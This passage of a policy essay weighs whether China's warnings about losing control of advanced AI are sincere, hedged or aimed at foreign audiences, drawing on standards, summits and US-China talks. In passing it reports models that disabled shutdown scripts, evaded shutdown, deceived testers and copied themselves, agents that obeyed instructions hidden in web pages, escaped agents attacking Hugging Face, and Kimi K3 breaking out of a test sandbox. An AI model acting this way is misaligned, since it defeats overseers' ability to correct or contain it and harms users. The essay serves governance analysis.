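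The drafters could still create demand for frontier research without requiring anything impossible. Shanghai AI Lab already runs tests for deception and self-replication. If the standard required these tests, every company selling agents in China would need people who could run them and work out why a model failed. Chinese standards already allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, according to the Reuters report, so independent testers could do some of this work.

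### Planning for dangerous abilities in advance

Zhang and colleagues propose building such tests into China's existing system through frontier safety policies, also called frontier safety frameworks. Developers would set thresholds for dangerous abilities and plan safeguards for each one. The idea comes from Western AI companies, but they argue that it suits Chinese emergency management. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A frontier safety policy would serve the first two phases, helping to prevent emergencies rather than limit their harm.

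The proposal would add two requirements to the compulsory registration of AI models. First, a developer would have to keep a frontier safety policy with several thresholds above its current model's abilities. For example, one threshold might be a model that can copy itself to another server without help, and the developer might promise to keep any such model off the internet until stronger safeguards were in place. Either developers or the regulator could set the thresholds. Second, the developer would have to test its model for catastrophic risks, perhaps with Shanghai AI Lab's tests, before the regulator approved it.

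This would create more demand for research than anything in the current documents. To set a threshold above what models can do today, someone has to work out what the next dangerous ability looks like and how to measure it.

Much of what the proposal needs is already in place. The CAC has the registry, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking ability, though it hasn't published the results. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. So the science is mature enough for a basic rule, and China's lack of one reflects a choice about priorities.

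Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such policies work best for foreseeable and measurable risks. Companies may also hide bad results, and officials may write rigid requirements. I would add that a test at registration comes too late to prevent an accident during training, unless the policy also requires earlier tests.

The proposal comes from researchers at Tsinghua and other Chinese and foreign universities, and it doesn't commit any ministry. Some Chinese legal scholars want something similar, and a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined an AI law that would require developers to guard against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control, Concordia AI reports. Officials will have these texts to start from if they decide to regulate loss of control. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's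 *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. But in April two articles in state media argued against a single comprehensive law for now, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

### The ordinary-failure objection

A sceptic can say that all these agent rules would exist even if nobody in Beijing worried about losing control of advanced AI. Agents delete files, leak passwords and follow instructions hidden in web pages, and any government that wanted people to use them would have to respond. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the May policy as part of the AI+ push, and the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026) links the state's efforts to vulnerabilities in new open-source technology.

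I think the sceptic is mostly right about why officials acted, but the measures may still help with frontier risk. Activity logs, narrow permissions and a working off switch make it harder for any system to do damage, whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues also point out that OpenClaw's mistakes, though far from catastrophic, were real cases of an AI acting against its user's intentions, and that they gave Chinese agencies practice in responding to such cases.

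To tell the two motives apart, we can look for requirements that a company would not adopt just to keep its customers happy. For example, a company might have to check whether an agent tampers with its own shutdown script, report an escape during training, or delay a popular product that fails a deception test. None of the steps so far includes such a requirement. Regulators may ask for some of this in private, since companies are often in contact with the CAC, but such requests would be hard to enforce evenly across a large industry.

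The hedging reading fits how officials have handled agents better than how they have handled systems that resist control. On agents, they issued a warning in February, a policy in May and a plan for a mandatory standard in June, as we would expect if they had been waiting for a trigger. But TC260 wrote about models copying themselves in February 2024, and more than two and a half years later no developer has to test for it. Defenders of the reading can answer that the trigger for rules on self-copying and other resistance to control hasn't come. That answer will be weaker if the agent standard appears without a test for resistance to shutdown, because TC260 has already described models that disabled their shutdown scripts, and the drafters have until the end of 2027 to write such a test.

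## Who the statements address and when they are made

The gap between China's warnings and its rules could mean that officials wrote the warnings for foreigners. If this diplomatic reading is right, Chinese statements about loss of control should be stronger in English and at events abroad, more frequent around summits, and weaker in texts that officials write for one another.

### Statements by audience

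| Date | Speaker or document | Main audience | What it contains on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | Party leaders | Technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| July 2025 | Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan | Foreign governments | The formula about safe, reliable and controllable AI |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Mostly Chinese regulators and developers | Preventing loss of control as a principle |
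| May 2026 | Three-agency policy on agents | Chinese officials | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | Chinese and foreign | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| 1 September 2026 | Wang Lihong of the CAC | Chinese | An emerging risk of extreme loss of control |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Chinese | Six risks, none of them loss of control |
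| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Chinese and foreign | Reports of models that evade shutdown and deceive testers |
| 24 September 2026 | Xi at the White House | American government | AI development "always under human control" |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi to Trump in Shenzhen | American government | AI should remain under human control |

Wang gave the strongest warning of any named official in the table, and she gave it to a Chinese audience. She would have had little reason to bring up runaway AI there if she only wanted to impress foreigners.

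Chen's article, published twelve days later, suggests the opposite because it leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, which Wang included. Both men were writing for Chinese readers, so the audience can't explain the omission. The difference probably comes from their jobs. Wang's agency guides the committee that writes the Framework, while Chen's ministry deals with spies and foreign threats. NDTV reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. He seems to have been much more worried about who controls a powerful model than about whether anyone can control it.

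In a conversation published by ChinaTalk in May 2026, Matt Sheehan suggested that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists using AI, because their fears centre on the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, disagreed. He said he could think of no regime more inclined to plan for catastrophic worst cases than the Party under Xi. He attributed its weaker interest in AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons to assumptions about the technology, and said those assumptions might already be changing. If Gewirtz is right, the security ministry could quickly add loss of control to its list once it believed AI was capable of it, which would fit the hedging reading.

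Xi is the only person in the table who addressed both domestic and foreign audiences, so he offers the fairest comparison. The principle he gave foreigners is more striking than the list of systems he told the Politburo to build, but the list required more of its audience and led to TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies. In Shanghai, Xi also told authorities to watch both the "intrinsic" and the "derivative" risks of AI, according to NDTV. These terms are close to the Framework's own categories, so his speech to an international audience seems to have drawn on the wording of domestic technical documents.

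Xi's speeches abroad also reach Chinese officials. State media print them, and ministries pick up the phrases. This makes it hard to separate his domestic statements from his foreign ones, so people lower in the hierarchy provide clearer evidence.

Some of that evidence supports the diplomatic reading. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Four months earlier, state media had carried arguments against a single comprehensive law. Sun's claim was consistent with the State Council's plan for the year, which had also called for faster progress, but he presented only the more encouraging side of the debate to his foreign audience.

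Other evidence counts against the idea that the Framework is meant to win over foreigners. Sheehan asked people involved in version 2.0 what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant for policy. They said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought of it. Anyone using the Framework to win over foreigners would have given a well-connected American a better answer. The official summaries of the CAC's World Internet Conference in November 2025 also left out AI safety, even though the event had foreign experts on stage and was an obvious opportunity to promote the subject.

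### Chinese and English versions

A government that wanted to sound more worried abroad could do so most easily by changing the wording in translation. A few cases look like this, including CnAISDA, whose name and founding document sounded more cautious in English than in Chinese.

Version 1.0 of the Framework may be another case. Its official English text is slightly firmer about AI trying to seize control than the Reuters report carried by NDTV, which was presumably based on the Chinese. If so, TC260 sounded a little surer of the danger in English than in Chinese. The difference is small, and a translator could have introduced it without any instructions, just by trying to write natural English.

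Journalists can also strengthen the wording, as Reuters did with the May policy on agents. Readers who rely on English reports may therefore attribute a journalist's exaggeration to Beijing.

The announcements after Xi's visit to Washington in September are a better test, because both governments published nearly the same sentences. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026". In the State Council's English text, it is an "AI Dialogue", also on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026".

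The change of name from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" was Trump's idea. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House claim that both leaders had agreed on the new term. China's Foreign Ministry was more careful, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, while continuing to use "artificial intelligence" itself. If the ministry had been eager to present China as alarmed about superhuman machines, it could have adopted the US term.

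Neither announcement mentions human control. Xi had raised it twice at the White House on 24 September, at the arrival ceremony and in the talks, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). China may have asked for the phrase in the agreed text and been turned down, or it may never have asked. Outsiders can't tell which, and only a rejected request would show that the phrase mattered to Chinese negotiators.

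### A crowded calendar

Framework 3.0 came out ten days before Xi arrived at the White House. TC260 publishes the Framework every September at a domestic cybersecurity event, including in 2024 and 2025, when no such visit was ten days away. Framework 3.0 would almost certainly have appeared in mid-September 2026 without a summit, so its date is not evidence that the government was trying to seem responsible on AI for diplomatic reasons.

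The summit could still have influenced the contents. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold AI talks. The drafters therefore had four months to adjust the text with Washington in mind. We would need earlier drafts to know whether they did.

Wang and Chen may have been reacting to the summit, to the coming cybersecurity week, or to other recent events. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic were warning that powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and Chinese policymakers were following the debate. Escaped OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The summit is an unlikely motive for Chen. His article calls American models a threat to Chinese infrastructure, which is an odd way to prepare for a state visit eleven days later, unless he meant it as pressure.

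Counting the statements made near a summit doesn't help much either, because summits are so frequent. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks that summer in which the G7 met AI executives at Évian, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union ran two more meetings, and China was preparing the World AI Conference.

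Suppose eight large meetings a year deal with AI, evenly spaced, and we count a statement as timed for a meeting if it comes within two weeks before or after one. Those periods cover 32 of the year's 52 weeks, so about 62 per cent of statements would count as timed for a meeting even if officials had picked their dates at random. To show that statements cluster around meetings, we would need a long list of them, including routine ones that were never translated, and a share well above 62 per cent.

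A domestic policy cycle could instead explain the timing. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that China first controls a new technology's effect on speech, then harnesses it for growth, and only later governs its wider social effects. For AI, he dated the control phase to 2021 to 2023. The AI+ campaign belongs to the second phase, and he saw the rules on AI companions, finished in April 2026, as the start of the third. If he is right, Chinese officials would be talking more about the dangers of AI in 2026 regardless of who visited whom. We can't infer from this whether they will choose to govern loss of control, since the companion rules deal with addiction and minors.

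Loss of control is also not an obvious subject for much of China's diplomacy. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Many of these governments probably want access to AI more urgently than protection from a system that resists shutdown. Officials thinking only of this audience would have talked about cheap models and training, and could have omitted self-replicating machines.

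### Calls for a slowdown

For sceptics, the most damning evidence is Beijing's reaction to American calls for slower AI development. Thorbecke reports that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings from Silicon Valley as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Sceptics would say that a government that writes about machines seizing control should have welcomed an offer to proceed more carefully.

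No one who could have kept such an offer had made one. The calls came from people in and around AI companies, and Trump had rejected the idea, as China did. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

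A pause would also suit the leader better than the follower. If Chinese models are nine months behind American ones and everyone stops for a year, they will still be nine months behind at the end, and Chinese developers will have lost a year in which they might have caught up. Meanwhile, the United States has kept tightening its limits on chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. An official in Beijing would almost certainly judge a proposed pause in light of those limits.

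Distrust makes a pause even less attractive. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point if both China and the United States kept to it, and would have no effect otherwise. If Chinese officials think there is a one in five chance that the Americans would comply, the expected benefit falls to 0.2 points, but China would still give up the same progress. Officials could therefore refuse whether they take the danger seriously or think it is imaginary.

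We learn more from how China treats safety measures that would not make it fall behind in the AI race. It has accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, which require little of it. According to NDTV, it has not proposed anything like the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates. Chinese regulators could also require tests for loss of control without asking any other country to slow down, but they haven't. This is better evidence that frontier risk is a low priority than anything Beijing has said about American motives.

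Huawei's Eric Xu suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up to feel the risks, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. As a plan for safety, this is backwards, because speeding up to test for a suspected danger increases the danger. Huawei also sells AI chips and would benefit from a faster race, so we should discount the remark somewhat.

He may be out of date anyway. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If she is right, foreigners who search for the familiar English terms will miss some of the work, and perhaps some of the concern about it.

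Still, Xu's remark probably describes a common view among Chinese executives better than the Framework does. Kimi K3's escape gives them a reason to stop putting off safety research.

### The talks with Washington

Chinese officials seem to have been reluctant to discuss AI safety with the United States, though we would expect them to have pressed for talks if they used the subject mainly to gain standing abroad. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration pushed hard for the subject but at first got the "cold shoulder" because Beijing resented American export controls. Beijing agreed to talk when it saw that the world expected leadership from both countries and that talking had little downside.

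The US and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to a history of the talks from Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the science ministry, the CAC and two other agencies took part in a supporting role, and that China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks.

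This is the best evidence for the diplomatic reading apart from the story of CnAISDA, and it concerns people who were present. But it shows only that China was looking after its relations with one country, not that it invented a concern about runaway AI to impress the world.

Washington also seems to have revived the talks. The Trump administration had mocked AI safety until the Mythos model alarmed it in the spring of 2026. In May, Sheehan said he thought the American side was pushing the topic, though he noted that he was not relying on inside information. Chinese state media and commentators said much the same and attributed it to American fear of losing the AI race. Their explanation flatters China, but two Americans who had no reason to flatter it also said that the American side asked first.

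In September 2026 Tsinghua University published a commentary complaining that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, so the United States was shaping many of the proposed items. This counts against the diplomatic reading, since a government seeking influence would have brought its own proposals. It also counts against the sincere reading, because officials who badly wanted help with a technical problem would have had a list of questions.

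The talks began that month. Reuters had reported beforehand, in Chen (2026), *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, that they would be the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term, but they took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to the commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the AI dialogue as part of their trade talks and have already held a first session.

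The arrangement suggests that both governments see AI safety as one item in a larger negotiation. It is weak evidence about China in particular, because the United States also gave the job to its trade negotiator.

The subjects proposed for the talks are at least relevant. Bessent said that future discussions could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that he also expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan had recommended talks about testing because, he said, Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks were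 far below the American level. He attributed this partly to companies being busy with compulsory checks and having little interest in voluntary ones. He also warned that learning to test for a dangerous ability can help a country build it.

The next session was due before the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi again said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi planned to work together on "reasonable rules". This is hard to reconcile with what he said about regulation at the summit.

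The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

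Even a firm agreement of this kind would cover only part of what the Framework warns about. It would settle who may give an order but wouldn't help with a system that disobeys. The phrase "human control" is convenient for diplomats because it covers both problems, but deciding who may give military orders requires no research into why models resist correction.

The incident channel is closer to the Framework's concerns, since a laboratory that lost control of a model might need to warn the other country within hours. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two months after the agreement, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An alert also depends on someone noticing the incident and being willing to admit it. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a crisis-line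 call from the Pentagon about a spy balloon in 2023.
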